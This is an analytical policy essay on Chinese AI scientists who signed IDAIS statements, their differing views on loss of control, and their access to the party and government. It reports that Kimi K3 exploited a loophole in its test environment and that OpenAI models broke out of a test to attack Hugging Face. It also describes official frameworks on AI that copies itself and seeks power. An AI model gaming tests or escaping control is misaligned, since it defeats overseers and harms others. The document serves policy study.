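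In the London text, which Zhang's institute published in *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (Tsinghua AIR, 2026), the signatories predicted that, on current trends, people with minimal resources would gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. If this has not happened by about April 2027, the signatories should, by Haas's test for an epistemic community, revise their account or withdraw from the debate. They mention loss of control only near the end, as a later danger. This may reflect the meeting's topic, AI-enabled attacks, more than a change in their beliefs.

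### Who signed from China

According to the lists in IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks*, 25 people from Chinese institutions signed at least one of the first four statements.

| Institution | Signatories, with the statements they signed |
|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | Andrew Yao, dean of its Institute for Interdisciplinary Information Sciences and of the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute (all four); Zhang Ya-Qin, dean of its Institute for AI Industry Research (Oxford, Beijing, Shanghai, probably Venice); Xue Lan, dean of Schwarzman College (Beijing, Venice, Shanghai); Xu Wei, vice dean under Yao (Shanghai); He Tianxing, assistant professor (Venice, Shanghai) |
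| Beijing Academy of AI | Zhang HongJiang, founding chairman (Oxford, Beijing, Venice); Huang Tiejun, chairman (Beijing); Wang Zhongyuan, director (Beijing, Venice) |
| Chinese Academy of Sciences | Zeng Yi, director of an AI ethics and governance centre (Oxford, Beijing, Venice) |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Research scientists Lu Chaochao (Venice, Shanghai), Yang Chao (Venice) and Fu Jie (Shanghai) |
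| Peking and Fudan universities | Yang Yaodong, Peking (Beijing, Venice); Gao Qiqi and Pan Xudong, Fudan (Shanghai) |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank | Wei Kai, director of its AI institute, and Hu Naying, of the same institute (Shanghai) |
| Model developers | Zhang Peng, chief executive of Zhipu, now Z.ai (Beijing); Tang Jie, its chief scientist and a Tsinghua professor (Venice); Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance (Beijing); Zhu Yibo, co-founder of StepFun (Shanghai) |
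| Other companies | Tian Tian, chief executive of the AI security company RealAI (Beijing, Shanghai); Edward Tian, investor and chairman of AsiaInfo (Beijing) |
| Others | Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister (Beijing, Venice, Shanghai); Brian Tse, chief executive of Concordia AI (Shanghai) |

It is unclear whether Zhang Ya-Qin signed in Venice, because one IDAIS list of signatories includes him and another does not. He and Yao signed in London, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026).

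Fourteen of the 25 signed only once, and who signed varied partly with which institutions hosted the meeting. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024) records that the Beijing Academy of AI co-hosted the 2024 meeting in Beijing, where three of its leaders signed. The Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory were partners for the 2025 meeting. Five of their researchers signed that statement, and nobody from the Beijing academy did. A missing name may mean only that the person was not invited or could not travel. But a group whose membership changes with the venue has fewer chances to work out a common view than one with stable membership.

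### The same warning for different reasons

The signatories' shared values are easy to identify but hardly distinguish them from other people in China. China's leader, Xi Jinping, also says that humans must stay in control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from an American AI safety institute, quotes him calling in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control".

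Shared causal beliefs are harder to establish, because joint texts cannot show what each signatory thinks. The short remarks published with the Oxford statement differ in emphasis. Yoshua Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained a system, and Stuart Russell added that those who could not do so should not build it. Zhang called for governments and companies to invest heavily in safety research and engineering, and Yao stressed working together as a global community. Zhang and Yao had both signed demands as strict as Bengio's, so the difference may come from what they chose to tell the press.

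Zeng gave his own explanation when he briefed the UN Security Council in July 2023, saying that AI could lead to extinction because people had found no way to stop it from exploiting human weaknesses. Xue is a governance scholar, and the organisers of the Shanghai meeting listed him among the governance experts. He presumably relies on others for the technical account of how a model might escape. This reliance does not exclude him from an epistemic community under Haas's definition, but it makes his signature weaker evidence that the technical account is widely shared.

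*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* examines the speeches and papers of three other senior figures: Huang Tiejun; Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory; and Zhang Bo, head of Tsinghua's Institute for Artificial Intelligence. All three worry about losing control of AI, but they give different accounts of how it would happen.

| | Why control may fail | When | Remedy |
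|---|---|---|---|
| Huang Tiejun | AI learns almost everything and runs thousands of times faster than people | Human-level AI by about 2045 | Stronger defences; in 2023, also a six-month pause |
| Zhou Bowen | Work on safety lags behind work on capabilities | No date; the risk depends on the gap | Safety and capabilities that advance at the same rate |
| Zhang Bo | Current AI is opaque and unreliable, and intelligence needs some freedom from control | Already happening in 2022 | A new kind of AI that also uses explicit knowledge, and supervision at every stage |

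Zhou and Zhang Bo disagree about whether a more capable AI system can also be a safer one. Zhou assumes it can, and proposes what he calls the AI-45° Law, named after the line on a graph along which safety and capabilities rise equally. Zhang Bo sees a built-in conflict, because he thinks a machine that completely obeys human control cannot become very intelligent. If he is right, a developer that keeps improving its model will eventually have to accept less control, however much it spends on safety. He has also said that machines that surpass human intelligence should be restricted.

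The scientists also use "loss of control" to mean different things. In 2022 Zhang Bo said that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary", meaning that neural networks behave in ways their makers cannot predict or correct. The Shanghai signatories meant systems that work against their makers' efforts to control them. An engineer could fix many of the failures Zhang Bo described without addressing the problem that worried the signatories. In the same speech he dismissed concerns about the misuse of AI to make weapons, which the Beijing signatories made one of their five red lines two years later. He may have changed his mind since, as many people did when the models improved.

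Huang's position has moved the most. In 2015 he hoped that humanity would merge into the "even more magnificent" evolution of a superhuman brain, which is hard to reconcile with firmly wanting humans to stay in charge. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause on training the largest models, and in 2025 he argued for strengthening safeguards rather than making AI less capable.

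Some of these differences may come from vocabulary. Zhang Bo warned of catastrophe if AI develops "subjective consciousness", which probably meant something close to what English-speaking researchers call long-term goals and awareness of its own situation. A translator can resolve that difference. But in a 2021 paper, Huang and six colleagues used "consciousness" both for the ability to learn efficiently and for a quality that lets AI evade control, so the concept itself seems confused.

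The three men are also a poor sample of the IDAIS signatories. Huang signed only in Beijing, Zhou attended the Shanghai meeting but is not listed as a signatory, and Zhang Bo signed none of the first four statements. Their disagreements show that China's senior AI scientists as a whole do not share a diagnosis, though a smaller group might. Zheng Nanning, a former president of Xi'an Jiaotong University who is not on the IDAIS lists, came close to the Beijing signatories on one point when he warned at a Shanghai conference in 2025 that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human forecasts and control.

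Chinese scientists' public statements are an imperfect guide to what they believe. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, experts generally avoid contradicting party guidelines but have considerable freedom while the leadership has no settled view. Many of the comments it collects come from speeches given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad, so the scientists were probably not trying to impress foreigners. Some may still have wanted to be seen as far-sighted.

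### What they accept as evidence

Several of the Chinese signatories work with foreign colleagues on reviews of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, lists Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Zeng as authors. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* names Xue, Yao, Zhang, Zhou and Brian Tse as members of its steering committee, alongside Bengio and Russell. They served in their individual capacities, and a long list of contributors does not show how much each person wrote or agreed with. But a scientist who joins such a review year after year at least accepts that experiments and published studies should decide the questions it covers.

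The Shanghai AI Laboratory has produced better evidence of a shared standard. In 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing severe AI risks, with thresholds for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, strategic deception and AI that does AI research on its own. Most of these match the Beijing red lines. A companion report tested 18 leading models against the thresholds. To run such tests, researchers have to decide what result would show that a model is dangerous, which they can avoid when they sign a general statement. Two of the laboratory's scientists had signed in Venice the year before, so the work fits the idea of a community that tests its beliefs. But it comes mainly from one laboratory. The Beijing Academy of AI has not been a major producer of safety research, though its chairman has warned about advanced AI for a decade.

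### Demands without a common programme

In the first three statements, the signatories repeatedly asked governments to register powerful models and developers to prove that their systems were safe. At Oxford and Beijing they also wanted developers to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety. In Venice they asked for international funds that would grow to a "significant fraction" of global spending on AI research. The demands are consistent enough to suggest a shared aim, though much of the consistency could come from the same organisers and core participants drafting each text.

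Outside the statements, the scientists' remedies imply different actions for a company. Suppose a developer doubles its model's ability to write attack software but improves its safeguards by only a tenth, and the model still cannot carry out an attack alone. Under the Beijing red lines, the developer could continue as long as it can show that the model has not crossed any of them. Under Zhou's law, safety has already fallen behind, so the developer should improve the safeguards or hold the model back. Under Huang's more recent advice, the developer should strengthen the safeguards without changing the model.

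The American arms controllers also had disputes, but they shared a proposal to limit missile defences. The Chinese scientists share no proposal that a company would clearly have to accept or reject. The nearest candidate may be the London signatories' call for developers and governments to delay the release of dangerous models when tests justify it, backed by law. A delay would matter particularly for models that anyone can download, which several Chinese companies release, because a developer cannot recall them.

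### People inside the companies

Company employees can belong to an epistemic community, as some did in Haas's ozone case. Employees of both Chinese and foreign companies have signed IDAIS statements, including Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #13* described Zhang Peng and Li Hang's signing in Beijing as notable. But all four signatories from Chinese model developers signed only once, and none of the 25 came from DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot AI. RealAI's chief executive signed twice, and Zhang Bo is its chief scientist. Their concern may be sincere, but RealAI sells protection for AI systems, so it benefits when other people worry about AI.

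Tang Jie's case shows that a scientist's signature on a joint statement can reveal little about his company's priorities. In Venice he signed a statement that developers should show their systems would not cross red lines such as those from Beijing, including the one on self-improvement. In July 2026 he told employees that Z.ai would spend two years working towards AI systems that can improve themselves, according to a Wall Street Journal report carried by Mint (2026). He also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", mainly to understand how AI makes decisions. His plan may be consistent with the Venice statement, because the red line allows self-improvement with human approval and help. He may consider the danger real and think that Z.ai can manage it.

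Some engineers at leading Chinese labs told the Journal that an existential threat seems distant. They said they were still months or more behind American labs and that the technology was immature. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab suggested that people at American labs may see more dangerous behaviour because their models are more advanced. She added that Chinese researchers do not have the same culture of evaluating effects on society. The Journal does not say how many engineers it spoke to or how it found them, so it is unclear how common their view is.

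Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, made a similar argument in public. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, an October 2026 Bloomberg column carried by The Korea Times, quotes him wondering whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", though he accepted that they needed balance.

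Xu and the engineers do not deny that advanced AI could be dangerous, but they disagree with the IDAIS signatories about when a developer should act and what should persuade it to. In Beijing the signatories wanted tests for each red line before there was a meaningful risk of crossing it, and in London they wrote that the world must prepare before dangerous capabilities emerge. A developer who waits to feel the risk will start preparing only after the model that poses it exists. Xu could fairly reply that detailed safeguards designed for imaginary systems often turn out to be useless, but that is a weak reason not to test.

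Other people in the industry already see problems. An American company, Frontier Security, reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model had exploited a loophole in its closed test environment. A DeepSeek paper co-authored by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, warns that the behaviour of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can be "untrustworthy". This warning is important because it comes from the top of a leading lab. But an engineer could call an agent untrustworthy because it deletes the wrong files, without believing that it might escape human control.

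### A small community or a list of names

This record has two plausible readings. The first is that China has a small epistemic community with little influence on industry. Its core would be Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Zeng, along with a younger group of researchers in Shanghai and at Tsinghua who run the experiments. They have signed statements repeatedly, take part in the same international reviews and have helped to turn general warnings into thresholds that others can test. The second is that IDAIS has collected signatures from people who agree that AI could be catastrophic but have no common explanation or programme. The high turnover, Tang's plans for self-improving AI and the disagreements among Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo all fit the second reading better.

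The second reading is more convincing for the 25 signatories as a whole. The first is plausible for perhaps ten of them, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests are the best evidence for it. The case for the first reading would be much stronger if those ten had given the same account of the danger in their own work before October 2023, when they had no joint text to follow.

An anonymous survey could help to decide between the readings if it asked about causes and remedies separately. Respondents would have to say how and by when they think control might fail, what observation would change their minds, and what a company should do now. The survey would also need answers from colleagues who had not signed. If 80 per cent of signatories and 75 per cent of these colleagues chose the same cause, for example, the belief would be common in the field rather than distinctive to signatories. Evidence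 of a community would be signatories agreeing with each other and with foreign signatories clearly more than with colleagues who had not signed. Company engineers would need their own sample, large enough to compare labs.

A citation study could examine the period before the core signatories met at Oxford. It would have to show that they were already citing one another and the same foreign research on deception or loss of control, and that papers from company labs later cited them. A reader who commented on *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* searched a map of scientific papers and found only eight clusters of AI safety research in which Chinese papers made up more than a tenth. Those clusters mostly covered attacks that fool a model, methods for explaining its outputs, and safe learning by trial and error, which are closer to Zhang Bo's worries than to the Shanghai statement.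 But keyword searches can miss relevant Chinese work. Qian has argued that many Westerners underestimate how far Chinese research on self-improving AI has come, partly because the researchers use different terms for it.

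## What access Chinese AI scientists have to the party and government

Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Zeng Yi, who are at the core of China's possible epistemic community, have all warned that AI could lead to catastrophe. All three hold official posts or have received public signs of favour from the party or government. But a post only helps to change lab practice if the officials who hear the advice can make decisions about AI companies, and some of them cannot.

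### Advisers and the officials who hear them

Much of the public information about these posts comes from *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). The paper was written for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, and draws on dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

| Adviser | Post or contact | Who hears the advice | What the listener can decide |
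|---|---|---|---|
| Xue Lan | External adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Senior government leaders or their staff | National regulations that bind companies |
| Xue Lan, Zeng Yi | National expert committee on AI governance, which Xue chaired | Ministry of Science and Technology | Ethical norms; one of several ministries that shape AI rules |
| Zeng Yi | Director of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance | Beijing's city government | Local policy, in the city where Z.ai is based |
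| Andrew Yao | Public letter from Xi Jinping in 2024 | Possibly Xi | Almost anything, but a letter of praise is not a request for advice |
| Fu Ying | Former vice foreign minister; heads a security centre at Tsinghua University | Diplomats, Chinese and foreign | What China says abroad, not what companies do |

Xue's advisory role looks the most valuable, because the State Council can issue rules that every developer must follow. His institute at Tsinghua has also made recommendations on domestic AI governance. But no public record shows which questions the State Council has asked him, or that he has ever successfully advised against something a company wanted.

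The expert committee's work is easier to trace. In 2021 it issued ethical norms for AI, which included a call to "ensure that AI is always under human control". But these were principles, and the committee advises the science ministry, while the CAC is the main regulator of generative AI.

Xi's letter praised Yao's scientific work. It probably protects Yao more than it gives him influence, since few officials would want to silence a scientist Xi had just praised. At a conference in Shanghai that July, Yao said that people had found a way to create a new species far more powerful than themselves, and "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated".

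Fu Ying has the best diplomatic contacts of the group, but she does not always take the scientists' side. In a February 2025 newspaper article, she disagreed with Yoshua Bengio about open models, which anyone can download. She accepted that such models may be easier to misuse, but argued that their openness makes problems easier to find. Several leading Chinese companies release open models, so her view on this question suits them.

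Yao, Xue and Fu all work at Tsinghua. Chinese academics often bring policy ideas to the leadership, and university presidents are generally party officials, so a senior Tsinghua professor usually has a connection to someone in government. Tsinghua also has ties to AI companies. In January 2026 it hosted a summit on advanced AI with Z.ai. ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* (2026) lists Z.ai's founder, the head of Moonshot AI and senior researchers from Alibaba and Tencent among the speakers. Tsinghua scientists can therefore reach developers without going through the state, but because the university helps start AI companies, it also has reason not to obstruct them.

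These advisers hold more formal posts than the Soviet Pugwash scientists did, and their role in policymaking is better documented, but none is known to have the personal access to China's leader that Velikhov had to Gorbachev.

### Other people the leaders listen to

A scientist's most direct access is a lecture to the Politburo, the two dozen or so people at the top of the party. The Politburo has held two collective study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who now directs the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, lectured at the first. Zheng Nanning lectured at the second, and a few months later warned that AI in charge of its own training could exceed human control. Both are respected engineers, but neither signed any of the first four IDAIS statements, so the party chose lecturers from outside the group that warns most publicly about catastrophe.

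The official summary of the 2025 session warned of "unprecedented risks and challenges" and called for systems of technical monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. Singer and colleagues thought the session might foreshadow regulation and that the scientists who founded CnAISDA might be influencing the leadership. Zheng may have influenced the text, but party staff prepare such sessions in advance, and his lecture could have been chosen to support conclusions they had already drafted.

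Gao still advises the government as a member of a national committee on AI strategy. He argued in Hong Kong that development comes first and that China should not restrict AI merely because of fears about it, according to sia.ru's Russian report, *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*. He made an exception for systems that can go beyond the limits set in their design or change their own goals. That exception covers much of what the IDAIS signatories worry about, so he may disagree with them mainly about whether the danger is close enough to justify limits now. But an official who wants to leave companies alone can still cite Gao, whose claim to expertise is at least as good as Zeng's or Xue's.

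Developers also have access to the leadership. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Premier Li Qiang and Xi within weeks of the release of the company's R1 model in January 2025. In April 2025 Xi visited a centre for AI start-ups in Shanghai, where he told developers and entrepreneurs that AI was "a young cause, and a cause for young people", according to ECNS's *AI push moves innovation into everyday life* (2026). These meetings were partly ceremonial, as Xi's letter to Yao was, but they give developers a chance to tell the leadership about AI and explain the drawbacks of restrictions.

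The security services are another source of advice. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China's spy chief reveals growing fears over AI's impact on communist party rule* (2026). Two months later Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a research institute linked to the intelligence services, wrote on the front page of the Central Party School's newspaper that institutions were lagging behind technology. Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports that he wanted faster legislation on AI and a national AI-based network to detect threats in real time. Yao or Zeng could agree with most of that. But the dangers Fu described were faked videos, manipulated opinion, cyberattacks and dependence on foreign technology, which he could explain without a theory of how AI might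 escape its makers' control.

### How the scientists got a safety institute

CnAISDA is the clearest case of Chinese scientists and their allies getting the state to accept something new. Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England that China also attended. Some Chinese experts then wanted China to have one. Singer and colleagues give most of the credit for CnAISDA to Fu Ying, Yao, Xue and Zeng, who all had government contacts and knew the foreign debate well.

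The idea became public in June 2024, when several Chinese speakers at a conference of the Beijing Academy of AI welcomed it. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" that month. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up institutions that seemed to be bids for the role, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute. In September, Zeng showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" as the rough equivalent of the foreign institutes. After months of rumours, CnAISDA launched in February 2025 alongside the AI summit in Paris, at an event hosted by Xue's institute and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, which Yao leads.

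The state had several reasons to agree, few of them related to catastrophe. CnAISDA let China take part in meetings of safety institutes, which are held outside the United Nations system that China usually prefers. As a network of existing organisations, it spared the government from choosing between rival groups. It also placed no requirements on Chinese developers and cost very little. In June 2025 it seemed to have no dedicated staff or budget, and its website was only in English. The British institute started with a budget of £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff.

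CnAISDA also had no domestic testing role at that date. Some of its members, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Beijing Academy of AI and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, did test models. They could do this without CnAISDA, and companies had no obligation to CnAISDA to act on the results. Another member, a centre for industrial development under the same ministry, was a surprising choice because it had done little work on AI. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may have been included to provide administrative support, or to argue for development against the members concerned with safety.

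China would probably have set up some counterpart without these four people, because ten jurisdictions had launched institutes by the time of the Paris summit and a government that wants a say in global rules has reason to send someone to their meetings. The scientists' influence is easier to see in CnAISDA's launch document, which called for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. When France and India announced their own institutes in January 2025, neither mentioned that advanced AI might be hard to control. A government interested only in its image could have copied their milder approach.

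The Chinese version of the document is slightly weaker. It calls for early warning about such systems but does not mention thresholds, which would have required someone to decide how much danger is too much. The names also differ, with safety before development in English and after it in Chinese.

It is also unclear who approved the project. Fu Ying wrote that CnAISDA had government support, but Singer and colleagues could not determine its exact relationship with the government. They thought the state planning commission might have backed it. It is hard to say how much the scientists' arguments mattered without knowing which official agreed or why. Any interviewees who helped set up CnAISDA also had reason to exaggerate their role.

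CnAISDA does not seem to have become much more powerful since. MIRI's memo of July 2026 still treats it as China's safety institute, with Xue, Zeng and Yao among its leaders, and cites a page of its website from that April. In December, People's Daily, the party's main newspaper, published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* (2026), a long article by Zhang Hongshi, who heads a provincial academy of social sciences. It assigned AI safety tasks to government departments, companies, industry associations and society at large, but did not mention CnAISDA. One article is weak evidence, and a network designed for foreign meetings may do useful work that newspapers don't report. But there is no public sign that by the end of 2026 it could test a company's model or delay a release.

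### Which words came first

If officials took their language from scientists, the scientists' versions should be older, and the official versions should repeat details from them that officials were unlikely to find elsewhere. The comparison below uses the earliest dated examples in the sources discussed here, so an older document could change some of the answers.

| Idea or phrase | Scientists and other experts | Officials | Probable origin |
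|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be safe, reliable and controllable | Principles drafted under Fu Ying, 2019; CnAISDA, February 2025 | Xi at the 2018 study session; Xi, July 2026 | Officials |
| AI always under human control | Expert committee chaired by Xue, 2021 | Science ministry, through the same text, 2021; Xi, July 2026 | Experts working for the state |
| Warning and emergency response | Venice statement, September 2024 | China's UN ambassador, July 2023; Politburo session, April 2025; Xi, July 2026 | Officials |
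| AI could end humanity | Statement on extinction risk, May 2023; Zeng at the UN, July 2023 | Commentary on the CAC's website, after September 2025; *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Abroad, then Chinese scientists |
| AI that copies itself and seeks power | Beijing red lines, March 2024 | CAC-guided framework, September 2024 | Abroad, possibly through Chinese scientists |
| A sudden leap in intelligence | Beijing red line on self-improvement, March 2024 | CAC-guided framework, September 2025; *Qiushi*, November 2026 | Abroad |

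The phrase about human control is the best evidence that the advisers had influence. In English translation, Xi used the same words in his July 2026 speech as Xue's committee had used in the 2021 norms. But the committee belonged to the state, and the wording is so general that officials could have written it themselves. It also has no technical content, so a company can say that its AI is under human control as long as someone can switch it off.

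The language of emergency response is much less likely to have come from the scientists. At the UN Security Council in July 2023, Ambassador Zhang Jun called for "effective risk warning and response mechanisms", fourteen months before the Venice signatories asked for emergency plans. He also said that humans must be able to press the stop button at critical moments. Zeng briefed the Council at the same meeting and warned of extinction, so neither man can have been reacting to the other's speech. China has similar warning and response arrangements for epidemics and industrial accidents, which officials could easily have extended to AI.

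In July 2024 the party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, which set economic and social plans for the next five years. Its decision included a plan for "an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The Beijing signatories had published their red lines four months earlier, early enough that they could have influenced the decision. Yao's speech about a new species and a report on AI safety led by Xue appeared in the first week of July, too late to influence a text that takes months to draft.

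The decision does not make clear which dangers the party had in mind. The party placed AI among public safety issues such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but the official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. The Chinese word *anquan* also means both safety and security, so a scientist and a police official could each read the same sentence as being about his own concern. A provincial official later wrote about the plan in People's Daily and called for research on "frontier safety technology" and on keeping general-purpose models controllable. That is closer to what the scientists wanted, but he was interpreting a decision the party had already made.

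The strongest textual match is in the AI safety framework published in September 2024 under the guidance of the CAC, the regulator that matters most to companies. According to a Reuters report carried by NDTV, the framework said that future AI might obtain outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power, and so compete with humans for control. Six months earlier, the Beijing signatories had named AI copying itself without permission and seeking power as two of their five red lines. These ideas are specific and do not follow from the usual Chinese concerns about political content or privacy.

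However, the framework's drafters could have found the same ideas abroad. In 2023 OpenAI had outside researchers test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources, and the results were widely reported. The framework also mentions self-awareness, which is not in the red lines but resembles what Huang Tiejun and Zhang Bo had written about consciousness. The drafters had probably read or talked to several people. A draft from before March 2024, or a list of the experts they consulted, would be much better evidence of where the ideas came from than the published text.

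The 2025 edition went further, saying AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence, then acquire resources and copy itself. It also made preventing loss of control a principle of governance. An expert's commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the principle was meant to guard against risks to human survival. By then a regulator had published the main elements of the scientists' warning in Chinese, for readers who included the companies.

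However, joint guidelines that the CAC issued in May 2026 list "operational loss of control" as a security risk of AI agents, next to poisoned data and system vulnerabilities. This suggests that the term there refers more to ordinary malfunctions than to a threat to humanity.

Zhang Hongshi's article shows how the meaning can change. Xi had spoken of "intrinsic and derivative" risks. Zhang classed false answers from models as intrinsic risks, and malicious use and systems that escape control as derivative ones. Most IDAIS signatories would reverse this, since they think loss of control could come from how a system is built and trained. Zhang also wanted safety measures to develop at the same pace as the technology, which sounds like the law proposed by Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. But China's 2023 rules on generative AI called for equal emphasis on development and safety a year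 before Zhou presented his law, so in this case Zhou may have given the party's slogan a mathematical form.

### What the party press said in 2026

Party publications held more than one view of AI when Xi spoke in July. In June a magazine published by *Qiushi*, the party's main theoretical journal, carried Yang Jianlei's essay *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026), which treated fear of machines replacing people as a misunderstanding. Yang argued that AI was a tool of production with no consciousness or values of its own, and warned that exaggerated ideas about it could lead to strategic errors.

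Xi opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July. He called for forestalling loss of control and compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), on *Qiushi*'s website, said that stability without speed was stagnation. The risks it listed were biased algorithms, narrow information, misuse of data and growing inequality. Although Xi had just mentioned loss of control, *Qiushi*'s editors did not yet treat it as the main point.

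Zeng spoke in Beijing thirteen days before Xi did. 观察者网's *AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026) quotes him in its title as saying that the risk of AI replacing humans and causing their extinction has always existed. The timing is weak evidence that he influenced Xi's speech, because he had told the Security Council almost the same thing three years earlier, and someone who repeats a warning every year will often repeat it shortly before an official speech.

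A foreign accident seems to have had a faster effect. On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 24 July *Qiushi*'s website published a commentary, *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (2026), in which Zhong Yan called loss of control a real risk. Zhong explained it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips and which turns the whole Earth into them. Zhong also cited Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of losing control, Elon Musk's warnings, and the doubts of the French computer scientist Yann LeCun, but no Chinese scientist.

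This weakens the case that Yao, Xue and Zeng taught the party to worry about AI. Party writers could read foreign experts for themselves, and a foreign warning may have been more useful to them because it made the danger look American. Zhong blamed the accident partly on the United States for paying too little attention to safety. In August, Meng Fanzhe (2026) drew a similar lesson in the People's Daily article *驾驭好人工智能这匹千里马*, which pointed out that Hugging Face had investigated the attack with a Chinese open model after American models refused to help.

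Chinese scientists may still have helped indirectly. Zhong quoted an estimate that Hinton gave at the 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai. Hinton was in the city that week for the IDAIS meeting, which Yao's institute helped to organise. If Yao and his colleagues brought Hinton to China, they helped Zhong, a party writer, to find Hinton's argument, even though Zhong did not mention them.

Chinese media reported more foreign warnings in September. *OpenAI首席科学家拉响警报* (观察者网, 2026) covered an essay in which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved the problem of monitoring and aligning advanced AI. The Global Times, a party-owned newspaper, reported a warning by three Anthropic researchers that out-of-control AI could destroy humanity before the end of this decade. Cowhig (2026) translated that report into English in *2026: US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*.

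The most striking official text appeared on 16 November, when *Qiushi* discussed an "intelligence explosion". The term comes from the British statistician I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that the journal warned that AI could then develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, a Carnegie researcher who studies Chinese AI policy, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. Some Chinese readers take the term more loosely to mean a "burst" of intelligence, but the warning about human survival is hard to reconcile with that milder reading.

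The article did not call for slower development, and it may have given only the journal's own view. Two weeks later, Global Times' *The real reason why US media is freaking out over China's AI* rejected an American prediction that China would soon panic about AI and restrain its companies. It praised China's rapid progress and its "robust measures" for safety. The next issue of *Qiushi* opened with a speech by Xi about online content, in which AI appears mainly as something to label and keep from misuse. Zaobao's *习近平：过不了互联网这关就无法长期执政 非危言耸听* notes that he gave the speech in November 2025, so its publication is not a retreat from the previous issue. The speech does show how the leadership sees AI when the subject is control of the internet.

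### Diplomacy, security and what scientists may say

Officials had reasons to use this language that did not depend on Chinese scientists, including diplomatic standing. China's early official warnings about losing control of AI were often for foreign audiences, such as the Security Council in 2023 and the Bletchley summit, where China signed a declaration on "catastrophic harm". In March 2025 China's ambassador in Washington said that AI might open Pandora's box. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026) presented Xi's July speech as a major country taking on its responsibilities. The *Qiushi* article appeared three days before Xi met President Trump, who said afterwards that the two had agreed on joint "guardrails" for AI. *Qiushi* comes out on fixed dates, so the timing may be a coincidence, though its editors chose the subject.

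Diplomacy is a good explanation for CnAISDA but not for the CAC's frameworks. A regulator that only wanted to impress foreigners would not have needed to revise a detailed Chinese text within a year and add a principle that Chinese companies would read. Showing concern abroad also commits China to little, as people close to the effort recognise. An essay on the website of Tsinghua CISS, which Fu Ying heads, describes experts who agree on shared risks and sign declarations, then watch countries return to fierce competition as soon as the panels end.

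Security is a stronger explanation for the rise in official concern during 2026. Chen Yixin warned that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could endanger China's critical infrastructure, and the attack on Hugging Face made such fears more credible. Sheehan (2024) had already observed that Beijing's safety concerns were tied to geopolitical competition and technological progress. The party has always wanted control over information and organisations, so it would need little persuading from scientists that uncontrolled AI is bad. But fear of foreign cyberattacks does not explain why a Chinese framework published in September 2024, almost two years before the Hugging Face attack, described AI copying itself and competing with humans. Those ideas more likely came from scientists, in China or abroad.

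A third possibility is that the party influences the scientists, who say what it already accepts. This fits the phrase "safe, reliable and controllable", which Xi used before the scientists did, and perhaps Zhou's law. It does not fit the warnings of extinction, which Zeng made in public more than two years before anything similar appeared on the CAC's website. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* adopts Sheehan's idea of a "world of ideas", which allows for influence in both directions. In this account, scholars and other experts suggest and frame policies while the leadership has no firm view, and officials later pick the parts they can use.

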